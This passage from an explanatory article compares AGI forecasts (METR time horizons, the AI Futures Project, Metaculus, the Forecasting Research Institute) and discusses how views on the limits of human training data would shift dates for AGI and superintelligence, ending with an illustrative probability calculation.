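He doubts that the limit can be detected early. Growth over any finite period can't show whether a process will keep accelerating, and the answer can also depend on how progress is measured. For example, when a system stops making mistakes, the average time between them becomes infinite, but its accuracy only reaches 100%.

### The latest forecasts and what they assume

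Ord's warning about measures applies to the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR's longest tasks take only 16 hours, and its best result by May 2026 had reached that limit. Ord points out that even a system with an infinite time horizon would only be perfectly reliable on tasks of this kind, and could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

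The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies heavily on this trend. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Growing from 16 hours to a 2,000-hour working year takes seven doublings, so at that rate AI would reach year-long tasks in the second half of 2028. This extrapolation is not the group's forecast of AGI, which also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

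The website Metaculus combines predictions from the public about two milestones. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction).

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
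| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. The easier Metaculus question requires a system to pass a fairly simple Turing test, score well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to identify the machine, and to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The institute's definition requires expert-level performance across a huge range of jobs, a much higher standard than matching the median person.

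The institute's dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and its experts gave a median chance of 80% that this will happen. The median date is 2050, so the chance of AGI by then is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The date by which AGI is more likely than not is therefore later than the table suggests. However, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

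Opinion has moved quickly before. According to Longterm Wiki, the Metaculus estimate has dropped from 50 years away to five since 2020.

Among these forecasts, only the Direct Approach explicitly assumes something about learning from human data, which is that the scaling law for human text will continue to hold. It doesn't account for a possible shortage of text, which *Now this is forecasting* raises as an open problem. The AI Futures Project's use of the time horizon implies that whatever has been lengthening it will keep working, whether that is human data, reinforcement learning or better software. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute questions contain no condition about human data. Individual forecasters may have considered it carefully, but a median doesn't show whether they did.

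The definitions contain some unstated assumptions about people. A system passes a Turing test by imitating people, so one that did better research than any scientist could fail the Metaculus questions by being too fast or too knowledgeable. The model car task requires skill with physical objects, which LeCun says text leaves out. If he is right, AI could reach the harder Metaculus milestone years after it matches people at desk work.

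### What each view implies for the dates

None of these forecasters gives separate dates for each view of human data, so the implications in the table are inferences from the arguments in earlier sections.

| View | Effect on the date of AGI | Effect on the date of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation levels off (Silver and Sutton) | Little delay | Depends on how fast systems learn from consequences |
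| Text omits physical knowledge (LeCun) | Delay until other data fills the gap | At least the same delay |
| Abstraction barrier | Little or none | Possibly a long delay, at the pace of experiments |
| Prediction has no human ceiling | Delay only if data or computation runs short | No pause at human level |
| Many human-level systems are enough | None | Soon after AGI, if groups work well together |

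Evidence that human data doesn't limit AI capability should usually change forecasts of superintelligence more than forecasts of AGI. Two people could agree that AGI will arrive in 2030 but disagree completely about how capable AI will be in 2035, because one expects progress to continue past human level without slowing down and the other expects it to be held back by the time laboratory experiments take.

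The dispute's effect on AGI forecasts can depend on how AGI is defined. Hassabis's standard requires a system to rediscover general relativity, so the abstraction barrier would delay AGI itself if it is real. Someone who uses that standard and someone who defines AGI as matching the median person could hold the same beliefs about AI and still give dates decades apart.

If many human-level systems are enough, superintelligence could follow AGI quickly in software but more slowly in fields that depend on slow experiments.

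Forecasters could include the dispute in their estimates by giving the barrier a probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence follows within five years of AGI if there is no barrier, and a 15% chance if there is one. If the barrier has a probability of 20%, the overall chance is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 43%

If the probability of a barrier is 80%, the overall chance of AGI is 22%. These numbers are invented, but if forecasters published their real ones, readers could update a forecast when an experiment strengthened or weakened the case for a barrier.
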